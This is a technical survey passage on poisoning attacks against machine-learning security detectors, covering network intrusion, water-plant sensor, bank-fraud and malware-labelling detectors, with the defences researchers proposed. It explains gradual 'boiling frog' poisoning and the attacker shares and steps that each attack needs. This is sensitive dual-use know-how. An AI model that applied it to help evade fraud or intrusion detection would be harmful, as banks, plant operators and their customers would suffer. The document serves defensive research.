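With a growing memory, the number of points an attacker needs rises exponentially with the distance to the exploit, so distant exploits require very many points. But Kloft and Laskov measured 20 real exploits, and the nearest and farthest lie at the first two distances in the table, where a growing memory adds less than 10% to the attacker's work. A growing memory also prevents the detector from following legitimate drift. Once the detector has stored a million points, a new point moves the centre by at most a millionth of the radius.

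Kloft and Laskov also examined other ways of choosing which point to remove from a fixed memory. The attacker progresses at about the same rate whether the oldest point or a random one is removed. Removing the stored point nearest to the new one keeps the memory varied, but in simulations the attack still progressed in proportion to the number of points, and faster in spaces with more dimensions.

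They tested this last rule on ten days of web requests recorded at Fraunhofer FIRST, a research institute, with exploits from Metasploit, a security testing toolkit. The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained and held 250 requests in memory. The attacker had to replace between 2% and 35% of them, or roughly 5 to 88 requests, before the detector accepted the exploit.

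The attack moved the centre about half as fast as the formula for a fixed memory predicts. Kloft and Laskov attribute this to the approximations needed to turn an ideal attack point into a real request. They built each attack request from pieces of ordinary ones and suggested hiding the text where the server ignores it, such as in the body of a request type that doesn't need one.

### When honest traffic pulls the centre back

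So far, every new point has come from the attacker. Now suppose that the attacker sends only a share ν of the traffic and that the honest points still average out at the original centre. An attack point moves the centre forward by 1/n radii. An honest point lies, on average, D radii behind the current centre and pulls it back by D/n. The expected change per new point is therefore

(ν − (1 − ν) × D)/n.

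At first D is small and the centre moves towards the exploit. As D grows, the honest points pull harder, until the two effects cancel out at

D = ν/(1 − ν).

On average, the attacker cannot move the centre beyond this limit, however long the attack lasts. An exploit D radii outside the ball therefore requires the attacker to supply a share ν of at least D/(1 + D) of the traffic.

For the farthest exploit, 0.179 radii outside the ball, the required share is 0.179/1.179, or 15.2%. For the nearest, it is 0.058/1.058, or 5.5%. These match the values Kloft and Laskov report. In their simulations, the attack for the farthest exploit succeeded when the attacker sent 16% of the traffic and failed at 14%. For the nearest exploit, it succeeded at 6% and failed at 4.5%.

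Honest traffic also slows down an attacker who has a large enough share. After i new points, the expected displacement is

D = (1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i) × ν/(1 − ν).

With n = 1,000 and the attacker sending 16% of new points, it takes about 3,340 new points to move the centre 0.179 radii. About 535 of these come from the attacker, who would have needed only 179 if there were no honest traffic.

Kloft and Laskov expect controlling such shares of the traffic to be prohibitively expensive on highly visible websites. But on a quiet server that receives 2,000 requests a day, an attacker can control a sixth of the traffic by sending only 400 more.

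The limit also depends on honest traffic not drifting. If it drifts towards the exploit for unrelated reasons, it helps the attacker. The calculation also assumes that the detector keeps accepting all honest points. In practice, some fall outside the ball as it moves away. These points raise false alarms and drop out of training, so they no longer pull the centre back, and the attack speeds up.

Kloft and Laskov therefore added a safeguard. If the share of honest points that raise an alarm exceeds a limit α, the detector stops updating and returns to a safe state. The limit on the expected displacement becomes

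D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

For an attacker who controls 5% of the traffic, a false alarm limit of 0.5% raises the maximum displacement only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii. In tests where the detector started with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a limit of 0.5% was loose enough not to interrupt normal operation.

This safeguard needs true labels only for flagged traffic. Operators are most likely to have these labels because analysts investigate alarms and can tell which were false. Investigating alarms also takes time, and Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new training data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false alarm rate confidently.

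Legitimate changes also cause false alarms. *Scalable Context-Aware Graph Attention for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Large-Scale Mobile Networks* (2026) reports that configuration changes and traffic growth in a live mobile network regularly moved measurements into new ranges. Experts had to reinterpret lasting anomalies as the new normal after planned changes took effect. A detector that stops learning whenever false alarms rise would stop just when it needs to adapt to such a change, and would stay out of date until someone found the cause.

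The formulas apply only to centroid detectors. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates the minimum number of poisoned items for three other methods, including the one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data.

### Poisoning a detector's estimate of normal variation

Kloft and Laskov kept the radius fixed partly because attackers could also target a learned radius. Many detectors do learn how much variation is normal. In *Antidote* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied one such detector, which monitors backbone networks, the high-capacity networks that carry traffic between regions.

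This detector records the volume of traffic on every link at regular intervals. It applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combinations of links whose volumes vary most. A few combinations describe most of the ordinary daily rise and fall in traffic. The detector subtracts this ordinary part from each new measurement and raises an alarm if the remainder is large. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic, increases the volume on all links along one path through the network. This increase shows up in the remainder unless traffic on that path already varied a lot in the data used to fit PCA.

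An attacker can poison a detector based on principal component analysis (PCA) by sending extra traffic of varying volume along a network path before flooding it. At the next retraining, PCA may include that path among its main directions of variation. The detector then subtracts much of the later flood as ordinary traffic. Keeping more principal components does not prevent this.

In the slow version of the attack, called "boiling frog" after the fable, the attacker spreads the extra traffic over several weekly retrainings. In the first week, the attacker adds little enough that most of it passes the detector and enters the training data. The retrained model tolerates more variation on that path, so the attacker can send more the following week. Rubinstein and colleagues found that moderate amounts of poisoned data substantially raised the attacker's chance of evading the detector.

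Their defence replaces ordinary PCA with a version based on robust statistics, which limit the influence of unusual values. Suppose, for example, that the volume on a link varies around 100 units with a standard deviation of 5, and an attacker adds 40 units in one interval out of ten. The standard deviation rises from 5 to 13, but the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median, rises only from about 3.4 to 3.9. The attacker's traffic therefore has little effect on a method that uses the median absolute deviation to look for large variation.

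Poisoning had little effect on the robust detector, which kept a better balance between missed attacks and false alarms than the original. But the protection depends on the attacker adding traffic in only a minority of intervals. If the attacker in the example added 40 units in six out of ten intervals, the median would move. The robust method also gives little weight to a legitimate new traffic pattern while it is rare, so the detector adapts to it later.

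### Poisoned sensors in a water treatment plant

Attackers on a network can choose the content of their own traffic quite freely. In an industrial plant, an attacker may control only one sensor, and its false readings also affect the machinery. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) studied this case in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*. In one example, the attacker tries to make a full water tank overflow by having the sensor report a low water level, so the controller keeps the inflow open. The detector receives the same false reading and would normally raise an alarm.

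Their detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a short sequence of readings and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar sequences accurately and unfamiliar ones poorly. At each moment, the detector takes the largest reconstruction error across all sensors. It raises an alarm only if this error stays above a threshold for a whole time window, so a brief spike does not cause an alarm. The operator regularly retrains the autoencoder on new readings that raised no alarm.

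A successful attack must meet three conditions. The poisoned readings must stay below the alarm threshold, or they will not be used for training. The final false reading must stay below the threshold after retraining. Normal readings must not start to raise alarms, because that would alert the operator.

Kravchik and colleagues tried two ways of finding suitable readings. In the simpler one, the attacker starts from a normal signal and tries a signal halfway to the target. If the detector raises an alarm, the attacker takes a shorter step. Otherwise, the attacker adds the new signal to the poison, retrains a copy of the detector and continues from there. The other method runs the detector's training steps backwards to calculate how a small change in the poison would change the trained model.

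They tested both methods on recordings from SWaT, a small-scale water treatment plant built for research in Singapore. They tried seven attacks that falsify a water level, each at four sequence lengths from 2 to 30 readings, for 28 combinations. The halfway method succeeded in 25 of them and the other method in 20. Some attacks needed only one poisoned sequence, and the most that any successful attack needed was 39.

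The threshold greatly affected how hard the detector was to poison. Readings were scaled to between −0.5 and 0.5, and the usual threshold was 0.2. At that threshold, an attack that slowly lowered the reported water level needed only one or two poisoned sequences. With a threshold of 0.1 and sequences of 10 or more readings, neither method succeeded within the 300 attempts allowed.

Several things would make the attack harder in practice. In many tests on artificial signals, the attacker needed several times as much poisoned data as the original training set contained. Supplying that much would take long enough that natural drift could undo the poisoning or an operator could notice it. Each attempt also took between 28 and 84 seconds of computing time, which is too slow for an attacker who has to respond to the plant in real time. The autoencoder's last layer could not output values outside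 −1 to 1, so poisoning could not make it accept arbitrarily large readings. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can’t Boil This Frog*, had already examined how robust such detectors are.

Kravchik and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector, including its retraining schedule. An attacker who doesn't know the schedule can space injections further apart than the longest likely retraining interval, but the attack then takes longer.

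They tried three defences:

- **A lower alarm threshold.** This forces the attacker to take smaller steps. The threshold could fall to 0.05 without causing false alarms in the SWaT data. Those recordings cover only eleven days, however, and a plant whose readings change with the seasons might need a higher one.
- **Longer sequences.** A false reading then has to fit a longer stretch of the signal. The detector's average F1 score on all the SWaT attacks fell only slightly, from 0.846 with single readings to 0.824 with sequences of 40.
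- **Two detectors with different sequence lengths.** Either one can raise the alarm, so the attacker has to poison both at once. In a test on artificial signals, a detector with sequences of 2 readings accepted the attack after 8 poisoned sequences, and one with sequences of 22 after 5. Together they held out for 62, which is more than six times the original training data.

The pair of detectors still eventually accepted the attack, so this defence only delays it. How useful the delay is depends on whether someone checks the readings independently, for example by measuring the water level by hand.

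These experiments used recorded data, which cannot react to the poison. In a working plant, a false low reading makes the controller open a valve, and the change in flow then appears in other sensors' readings. Such reactions can make the poison easier to detect and less effective. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, therefore added tests on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant. To plan an attack on it, they had to add two more neural networks that make predictions for the attacker.

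### What happens when attack data reaches training

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) uses the SWaT data to show how much damage attack readings can do if they get into training. The study added recorded attack readings to the normal training data of eleven detectors, in amounts equal to between 1% and 10% of the normal readings, with no gate to keep them out.

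Poisoning reduced the scores of some of the most accurate detectors the most. Local outlier factor compares the density of training points around a new reading with the density around its neighbours. Its F1 score fell from 0.876 to about 0.398 after only 1% poisoned data was added, probably because later attack readings had similar training points nearby. The score of an autoencoder that examined single readings fell by up to 0.302 from 0.867.

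PCA started lower, at 0.813, but never lost more than 0.045. This is consistent with the results of Rubinstein and colleagues, because their attacker designed the extra traffic to change the components that PCA would learn, while Ozbek and colleagues used existing attack readings without tailoring them to any detector. Ozbek and colleagues also reset each detector's alarm threshold using clean labelled data, which an operator who gets labels only after incidents may not have.

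In one test, they added the attack readings closest to the average normal reading, which an anomaly gate would probably have the most trouble keeping out. In small amounts, these readings often did less harm than randomly chosen attack readings, but at 10% they severely damaged several detectors that rely on distances or density. A gate that admits only the most normal-looking attack readings may therefore limit the damage while few of them have gotten through.

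### Gates with a longer memory

Gradual poisoning works because the gate compares each item only with the latest model. The gate could also compare it with older models, as does a 2009 system that Kloft and Laskov discuss. That system trains many small models on separate portions of the data and uses the earlier ones to screen the training data for the newest. Kloft and Laskov point out that an attacker who knows all the models can send items that they all accept. The older models still limit the attacker to smaller steps, because both the oldest and newest models in use must accept each item. Once the operator retires the oldest model, the attacker can take the poisoning a little further.

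Another option is a cumulative sum test, which keeps a running total that grows when items deviate from the prediction by more than a set allowance and shrinks when they deviate by less. A long series of slight deviations can then trigger an alarm even though no single one would.

*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) tried such a test on training data for world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. In a simulated pushing task, the test caught 40% of aggressively poisoned sequences while wrongly flagging 6% of clean ones. When the attacker prioritized staying hidden, it caught only 8% at the same false alarm rate, hardly better than chance. The result concerns one test and a different kind of model, but an intrusion detector's gate could have the same weakness, because an attacker who keeps each deviation within the allowance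 adds nothing to the total.

An operator could also limit how far the model moves from a trusted older version, as with spam filters. For the centroid detector, a limit of 0.05 radii would have kept out all 20 exploits, since the nearest lay 0.058 radii outside the original ball. But if legitimate traffic moved further than 0.05 radii, the detector would raise more and more false alarms until someone inspected recent traffic and approved a new starting point. If they approved traffic that included the attacker's items, the new limit would be measured from a centre that the attacker had already moved.

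## Bank fraud detectors that treat unflagged payments as legitimate

Unlike network packets, payments appear on customers' statements. A customer who complains about an unfamiliar payment can give the bank a true label for a fraud that its detector missed. Until a customer complains, the bank presumes that an unflagged payment is legitimate.

### Fast labels from analysts and slow labels from customers

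Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) described in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* how a company that monitors card payments gets its labels, based on their industrial partner's system. A classifier scores every authorised payment. Analysts check the riskiest ones by phoning the cardholder, then label each payment fraudulent or genuine. If they find fraud, they block the card immediately and usually review its other recent payments, so one alarm can produce several labels. These labels arrive quickly, but analysts have time for only a few alarms a day.

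For all other payments, the company depends on its customers to report fraud. Some customers rarely check their statements, and disputes take time to process. After a fixed period, such as a month, the company counts every undisputed payment as genuine. *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015), an earlier paper by the same group, explains that investigators typically assume customers will have reported any missed fraud by then. Card issuers also set a deadline for chargebacks (refunds of disputed payments), which in theory limits how late a label can arrive, according to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021).

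A label assigned at the deadline can still be wrong. If a customer overlooks a fraud, the payment stays in the training data as genuine.

### Why the two kinds of label need separate models

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues gave three reasons against combining all the company's labelled payments into one training set. First, the analysts' labels describe current frauds, while the late labels may describe methods that fraudsters have already dropped. Second, frauds are much more common among the payments that analysts check than among payments in general. Third, the classifier selects the payments that analysts check, so a model trained on them learns to separate frauds from genuine payments that look like frauds, and it may do badly on ordinary ones.

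In a single training set, the late labels would also far outnumber the analysts' labels. The larger of the study's two datasets covers 54 million payments over ten months, or about 180,000 a day. At that rate, eight days of late labels cover about 1.4 million payments, while analysts who check 100 cards a day cover 1,500 cards in 15 days.

The researchers therefore trained one classifier on the analysts' labels and another on the late labels, and combined their estimates of the probability that a payment x is fraudulent:

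P(x) = α × P_analyst(x) + (1 − α) × P_late(x).

They set α to 0.5, which gives both classifiers equal weight. They also tried adjusting α each day based on the classifiers' recent results, but this did no better than the plain average. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) later used a weighted combination of two such classifiers as well.

In tests on more than 75 million online card payments, about 0.2% of them fraudulent, training separate classifiers on analysts' labels and late labels and then combining them gave higher precision (the share of alarms that were real frauds) than training one classifier on all the labels. The classifier trained only on analysts' labels also had higher precision than the one trained on all the labels, although it was the worst at ranking all payments by risk. To test abrupt drift, the researchers joined payments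 from two non-consecutive months. After the change, precision fell by 7.7% for the combination of separate classifiers and by 12.5% for a classifier trained only on late labels.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues did not test the design against poisoning, but it should give partial protection. Analysts confirm every label in the fast training set, so undetected fraud can be labeled as genuine only in the late set. Poisoning the late set can still lower the combined score, which is the average of the two classifiers' scores. Suppose both classifiers give a certain type of fraud a score of 0.95, and poisoning lowers the late classifier's score to 0.5. The combined score drops to 0.725. If the analysts check only the 100 riskiest cards of the day, this could keep the fraud off their list, even though the classifier trained on confirmed labels still gives it 0.95.

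### Frauds that make room for larger frauds

*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulates an attacker who has taken over several customers' online banking through phishing or malware and can see their past payments. The attacker can't set labels directly, because the bank assigns them all, but the bank adds any fraud that passes the detector to the training data as legitimate. The attacker begins with payments that resemble the victim's own and tries larger ones after the detector is next retrained. This is gradual poisoning, as in the attacks on network detectors, except that the attacker also makes money at every step.

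An accepted fraud can help the attacker even before the bank retrains. These detectors compare each payment with the customer's history, such as the average amount over the past 30 days. The bank leaves known frauds out of this history but includes undetected ones, so a later fraud looks more ordinary for that customer.

The researchers used 470,950 real transfers that customers of an Italian bank made between October 2014 and February 2015. Experts had checked that these transfers were legitimate. Few real frauds were available, so the researchers added synthetic ones until frauds made up about 1% of the data. At most 627 of the roughly 4,800 frauds were real.

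They attacked six detectors:

- logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which both weigh up a payment's features in a single sum
- a small neural network
- a random forest, in which many decision trees vote
- XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors
- an "active learning" detector that combined the random forest with an autoencoder.

Each simulated attack lasted two months and targeted 30 randomly chosen customers. The bank retrained its detector every week or every two weeks. The attacker tested each fraud on a substitute detector before submitting it, and the quality of this substitute depended on what the attacker knew. With no knowledge, the attacker had to build the substitute from an older set of transfers. With partial knowledge, the attacker also knew which features the bank used and when it retrained. With full knowledge, the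 attacker had an exact copy of the bank's detector. The researchers tried a cautious, a medium and a greedy strategy at each level, and averaged every result over three runs.

### High detection rates and large losses

When the attacker had no or partial knowledge, the detectors caught the attack on 55% to 91% of victims, according to the paper's summary, though the lowest figure in its results is 53%. Even so, the average total stolen from the 30 victims ranged from €41,995 to €388,342.

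Losses can be large even when the detection rate is high, because the rate counts victims, not money, and treats a victim as protected even if the alarm comes after several thefts. In the costliest case, logistic regression protected 16 of the 30 victims. If those 16 lost nothing, the other 14 lost an average of about €27,700 each. The amount stolen grew by roughly 20% to 130% a week on average, so a few victims whose thefts the detector never flagged could account for most of the loss. In one test, the random forest protected 91% of victims, but the attacker still took €65,107.

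Partial knowledge gave the attacker no consistent advantage over having no knowledge. With full knowledge, the attacker could test every fraud on an exact copy of the detector, so the detectors flagged none of them. The fraud totals in this case ranged from €213,026 to €1,029,231.

It is less clear how much of this money the attacker gained by poisoning the model. With limited knowledge, the attacker got only about 55 to 114 frauds accepted, among some 476,000 payments. So few examples may hardly have changed a model trained on the whole bank's data, though they would have changed the histories of 30 customers considerably. Paladini and colleagues did not test the attack on a bank that had stopped retraining, so their results cannot separate the effect of poisoning the model from the effect of changing those histories.

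### Weekly or two-weekly retraining

Frequent retraining speeds up the gradual poisoning of a network detector, but Paladini and colleagues found a substantial difference between weekly and two-weekly retraining only when an attacker with full knowledge targeted the neural network. That attacker stole between €728,843 and €913,697 under weekly retraining, almost double the total under two-weekly retraining.

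Ventura's master's thesis from the same university, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2022), found a larger effect. It simulated a related attack on 15 victims and eight detectors. An attacker with full knowledge stole between €5.6 million and €11.3 million from the domestic victims when the bank retrained weekly, and between €1.0 million and €2.7 million when it retrained every two weeks. Ventura attributed the difference to faster poisoning. The gap was smaller when the attacker had partial knowledge, and with no knowledge the two schedules led to similar losses.

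The attacker's risk of being caught could explain this pattern. An attacker whom the detector never catches gains from every retraining, because each one allows another increase. An attacker with a poor substitute model also risks detection with every increase, which may cancel out the gain. Retraining less often would therefore protect the bank mainly against an attacker who knows its detector very well, and the detector would learn about new frauds from everyone else more slowly.

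### Training on simulated frauds

Paladini and colleagues proposed a defence that gives the detector examples of such frauds before an attacker does. At each retraining, the bank takes random legitimate payments and changes details that a thief would find hard to copy, such as the receiving account and the internet connection. It leaves the amount and time unchanged, because a thief can imitate those. The bank then runs the altered payments through a newly trained detector and keeps those it wrongly accepts. It labels these as frauds, puts them in the training set in place of the originals, and trains the detector again.

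These examples have no label delay, since the bank made them and knows their labels. The method assumes that the bank starts with training data free of the attacker's payments and knows roughly how such attacks work.

The table shows the totals stolen from the 30 victims, in thousands of euros, when the detector is retrained every two weeks. Each range covers the different strategies, and the columns for limited knowledge combine attackers who have partial knowledge with those who have none.

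| Detector | Limited knowledge, no defence | Limited knowledge, with defence | Full knowledge, no defence | Full knowledge, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42–105 | 0–30 | 265–347 | 65–127 |
| Active learning | 47–63 | 18–61 | 213–328 | 170–241 |
| XGBoost | 117–265 | 0–3 | 363–468 | 76–146 |
| Support vector machine | 187–350 | 1–96 | 836–1,029 | 162–308 |
| Logistic regression | 188–388 | 29–124 | 362–871 | 231–361 |
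| Neural network | 218–310 | 22–164 | 461–555 | 227–378 |

When the attacker had limited knowledge, the defence reduced losses by between 12.84% and 100% in 35 of the 36 combinations of detector, strategy and knowledge. In the other combination, which used the active learning detector, the loss rose by 31.89%. The paper's introduction mistakenly gives this figure as a reduction. When the attacker had full knowledge, the defence reduced losses by between 18.12% and 84.26%.

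The defence helped mostly by stopping the first frauds. It was less effective at catching the larger frauds that followed when the attacker got past that stage. For example, when a greedy attacker with no knowledge of the detector faced the support vector machine, the defence cut the total loss by 91%, but the weekly growth in the amount stolen almost doubled. Paladini and colleagues think their simulated follow-up frauds were too general to resemble the attacker's real ones. They also left for future work an attacker who redesigns the fraud method to get around the defence.

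The defence raised the number of false positives by between 13.37% and 82.72%, depending on the detector. The researchers had tuned the detectors to miss as few frauds as possible, so even without the defence at least about four in five alarms were false. The two test months contain about 2,800 payments a day, so at their original error rates the detectors would raise some 120 to 260 false alarms daily. In the experiments of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, the analysts could check 100 cards a day. A team of that size could not have checked all these alarms even without the defence.

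### An outlier filter meets ordinary-looking payments

The bank could instead try to remove poisoned payments before training. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, proposed an anomaly gate for this purpose. It requires a small set of examples that people have checked, which the operator divides by label. In one version, the gate gives each new training item a score q(x), the distance from x to its fifth-nearest neighbour among the trusted examples with the same label. It discards the item if

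q(x) > t,

where t is a high percentile of the scores of the trusted examples themselves. At the 99th percentile, the gate should discard about 1% of genuine items.

On a public set of spam and legitimate emails, the researchers trained a linear classifier on 200 messages. Adding 40 poisoned messages raised its error rate from 11.2% to 19.5%. With the gate, the error rate was 11.4% with or without the poison. But the attack was designed only to do as much damage as possible, not to make the poisoned messages look normal, so most of them lay far from any genuine email. When the researchers instead flipped the labels of genuine examples, the gate was much worse at detecting them.

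An undetected fraud is a similar case, because the attacker designs it to resemble the victim's own payments and the bank labels it legitimate. The gate then compares it with legitimate payments and measures it as close to them. Paladini and colleagues tested two versions of the gate, one based on nearest neighbours and the other on an autoencoder. Neither helped consistently. Average losses ranged from 32% lower to 46% higher, depending on the detector, the version of the gate and the attacker's knowledge. The team attributed this variation to the random choice of victims. When the attacker had no knowledge of the random forest detector, its average losses were €68,122 and €79,861 with the two gates, compared with €3,836 with training on simulated frauds.

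The gate checks for unusual payments among those labelled legitimate, and these frauds are not unusual enough for it to catch. Training on the simulated frauds helps the detector recognise combinations of details that suggest theft, even when the amount and time look normal.

### What a late complaint would change

In the simulation by Paladini and colleagues, only an alarm from the detector can protect a victim. They considered this realistic because bank staff usually review only flagged payments by hand. That is a reasonable description of the staff, but it leaves out customers, who report some of the frauds the detector missed in the card system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues described.

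Leaving out complaints matters most for the largest totals. An attacker who steals €1,029,231 from 30 people takes an average of about €34,000 from each. The full loss occurs only if none of them notices in time during the two months. A few people might go that long without checking their accounts, but it is hard to believe that all 30 would.

Because the thefts grow, even a late complaint can prevent much of the loss. Suppose an attacker takes €500 from a customer in the first week and 50% more each week after that, a growth rate within the study's observed range. The table shows the loss if the bank blocks the account as soon as the customer complains.

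| Customer complains after | Total stolen | Share of the eight-week loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | €1,250 | 5% |
| 4 weeks | €4,063 | 16% |
| 6 weeks | €10,391 | 42% |
| No complaint | €24,629 | 100% |

The simulation therefore probably overstates what the attacker could steal over two months. But it also assumes that every alarm stops the attack on that customer, which may understate the loss if a bank has too few analysts to act on alarms in time.

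A complaint also affects the training data. If analysts go through the customer's recent payments, as they do after confirming card fraud, they can correct the labels of earlier thefts that the customer overlooked. The corrected payments then drop out of the customer's normal spending history, and the next retraining can use them as examples of fraud. More frequent retraining then helps the bank, because other customers benefit from the corrections sooner.

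The effect of the new labels depends on where the bank puts them. In the design of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, disputed payments go into the late training set, where a handful of corrected labels have little influence among more than a million others. A bank could add them to the analysts' set instead, where each label has more influence. But either way, one customer's complaint corrects only the labels on payments from that account. Frauds against the attacker's other victims stay labelled "legitimate" until those customers also complain or an analyst recognises the same method.

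## Malware detectors whose labels take weeks to settle

Most computer users cannot tell whether a file is malicious, whereas bank customers can recognise a payment they did not make. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015) points out that labelling malware takes expert analysis, while anyone who can read can label a text. There are too many files for experts to examine them all. The antivirus company McAfee alone was receiving over 300,000 a day in 2014. People who train malware detectors therefore take most of their labels from antivirus products, whose verdicts on a new file can keep changing for weeks or months.

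### How a file gets its label

Labels usually come from VirusTotal, a website that runs more than sixty antivirus engines (the scanning components of antivirus products) on a file and lists their verdicts. *Measuring and modeling the label dynamics of online anti-malware engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 115 academic papers that use it. Public training data also depend on it. For example, the labels in EMBER, a dataset on Windows programs, come from VirusTotal results, according to *Weaponizing Ground Truth*.

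Antivirus engines often disagree, so building a training set requires a rule for combining their verdicts. Miller and colleagues used 32 engines and labelled a file malicious if at least four flagged it. Under this rule, a file's label changes from harmless to malicious if two engines flag it at first and five flag it a fortnight later.

Most label changes are from benign to malicious. Antivirus engines rely heavily on patterns from malware their makers have already analysed, so a new kind of malware can go undetected until the maker adds a pattern for it. Antivirus companies also prefer missing some malware to blocking legitimate programs. Among files that VirusTotal scanned more than once, Miller and colleagues found that 29.6% gained at least five detections between the first and last scan, while only 0.25% lost five or more. Early labelling mistakes therefore nearly always favour the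 attacker, as they do when a bank presumes that undisputed payments are genuine.

The number of detections can also change for reasons unrelated to new analysis. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) compared reports from two dates on ten malicious apps. For one app, the total stayed the same because one engine switched from "benign" to "malicious" while another did the opposite. For two others, VirusTotal had removed engines from the report that had correctly flagged the app. Such a removal could make a file close to the threshold "harmless" again without any engine revising its verdict.

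VirusTotal does not rescan a file when someone looks it up. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) used 25.1 million reports downloaded between December 2015 and May 2016, but some of the scans dated from as early as May 2006. The label delay therefore depends on how soon the engines recognise a file and how soon someone requests a new scan.

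### How long the engines take

In *We Need to Talk About AntiViruses* (2020), Botacin, Ceschin and colleagues examined VirusTotal's labels for Windows, Linux and Android malware on 30 consecutive days. The antivirus engines took about 19 days to detect most of the threats. If every file took that long, the attacker in the earlier example, who sends 20 harmful items a day, would have 380 labelled harmless at any time.

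The 19-day figure applies to most files, and a 30-day study cannot measure longer delays. Ceschin and colleagues report that the time researchers should wait before using a label ranges from ten days to more than two years. *Benchmarking Label Dynamics of VirusTotal Engines* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) recorded daily labels for more than 14,000 files over a year to help researchers tell when a label has become stable.

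Estimates vary with the sample of malware. Miller and colleagues cite a report by the security company Damballa in which antivirus products detected 66% of malware within a day, 72% within a week and 93% within a month. Most of these files got a correct label much sooner than those in Botacin's study, but 7% still lacked one after a month, and an attacker who wants to poison a detector needs files like these.

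A few files keep a false label for years. *Maat* (2020), which presents a method for labelling apps from VirusTotal reports, describes a malicious version of an Android app that the researchers made themselves. Every engine labelled it benign for years, until one flagged it as a Trojan in July 2019. Under the rule of four detections, the app would still have counted as harmless. Its label was stable throughout, so an operator cannot assume that a verdict is correct because it has stopped changing.

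### Training on labels from the future

Researchers usually collect files first and look up the labels later, when most verdicts have settled. They then use these labels to both train and test the detector. Many make sure that every training file is older than the test files, but Miller and colleagues argue that the training labels must also have been known before the test files appeared. They call this requirement temporal label consistency.

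Suppose that a new malware family produces 100 files a week for eight weeks. At the end of week 4, the antivirus engines begin to recognise it, including its older files. The operator retrains the detector at the end of every week, just after checking the latest verdicts. Suppose also that the detector catches the family's files as soon as its training data label the family malicious. The table shows how many of these files the detector catches with each kind of training label.

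| Week | Caught, using labels known at the time | Caught, using mature labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 2 to 4 | 0 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
| 5 to 8 | 400 of 400 | 400 of 400 |
| Total | 400 of 800 (50%) | 700 of 800 (87.5%) |

Both columns use the same files, learning algorithm and retraining schedule. The result with mature labels is better only because the first retraining uses verdicts that nobody had until three weeks later. With the labels known at the time, the detector learns after weeks 1, 2 and 3 to classify the family as harmless.

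Miller and colleagues measured this effect on 1.1 million programs submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. They trained an initial model on the first year and retrained it weekly for the remaining 18 months. To get mature labels, they had VirusTotal rescan files with fewer than ten detections, at least eight months after the period ended. With false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files, the detector caught 91% of malware when trained on mature labels, but only 72% when trained on the labels available at the time. Dividing the files at random inflated the measured detection rate by 20 percentage points. Keeping them in chronological order but using mature labels inflated it by 19, so ordering the files did almost nothing to make the test realistic.

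They also tried revealing each file's mature label a fixed time after the file first appeared. This shows how much the delay itself reduces detection when the detector raises false alarms on 1% of harmless files.

| Training labels | Malware caught |
|---|---|
| Mature labels at once | 92% |
| Mature labels after 1 week | 84% |
| Mature labels after 4 weeks | 80% |
| Only the scan results available at the time | 76% |

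Half of the 16-point loss occurs when the delay grows from zero to one week. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the figures for one and four weeks are optimistic, because some malware stays undetected for much longer.

Using mature labels in an experiment can also hide poisoning. The attacker's malware never enters training with a false "harmless" label, so an integrity attack that relies on provisional labels cannot work. The detector may then appear resistant to an attack that would succeed in practice.

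### Buying a few labels early

Miller and colleagues proposed having experts review a small number of files to get some labels sooner. At each retraining, their system first accepts every "malicious" label that the antivirus engines agree on. If the engines have not detected a file but the current model gives it a very high score, the system automatically labels it malicious. It then sends the highest-scoring remaining files to the reviewers and labels the rest harmless.

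With 80 reviews a day, the share of malware caught rose from 72% to 89%, again with false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files. Ten reviews a day raised it to 77%. Choosing files by uncertainty, the usual method in active learning, caught 17 percentage points less malware than the full method at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

The researchers simulated each review by revealing the file's mature label, so these results assume experts who are always right and answer before the next retraining. When the simulated reviewers missed 10% of the malware and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless files, detection fell from 89% to 82%. The workload is another difficulty. The dataset averages about 1,200 new files a day, so 80 reviews a day cover roughly one file in 15. At 300,000 files a day, the same proportion would require 20,000 reviews, although an operator could train on only a sample of the files.

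In this design, the model's own predictions can change a label only from harmless to malicious, so the attacker cannot use them to get malware labelled harmless. The attacker can still poison the training data with malware that the engines miss and the model scores low, because it enters training as harmless without review.

### Why drift detectors need prompt labels

An operator could also try to adapt faster by using a drift detector to decide when to retrain the model. Many drift detectors monitor the classifier's errors. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), for example, starts training a replacement classifier on new items when the error rate rises to one threshold, and switches to the replacement if the rate reaches a second, higher threshold.

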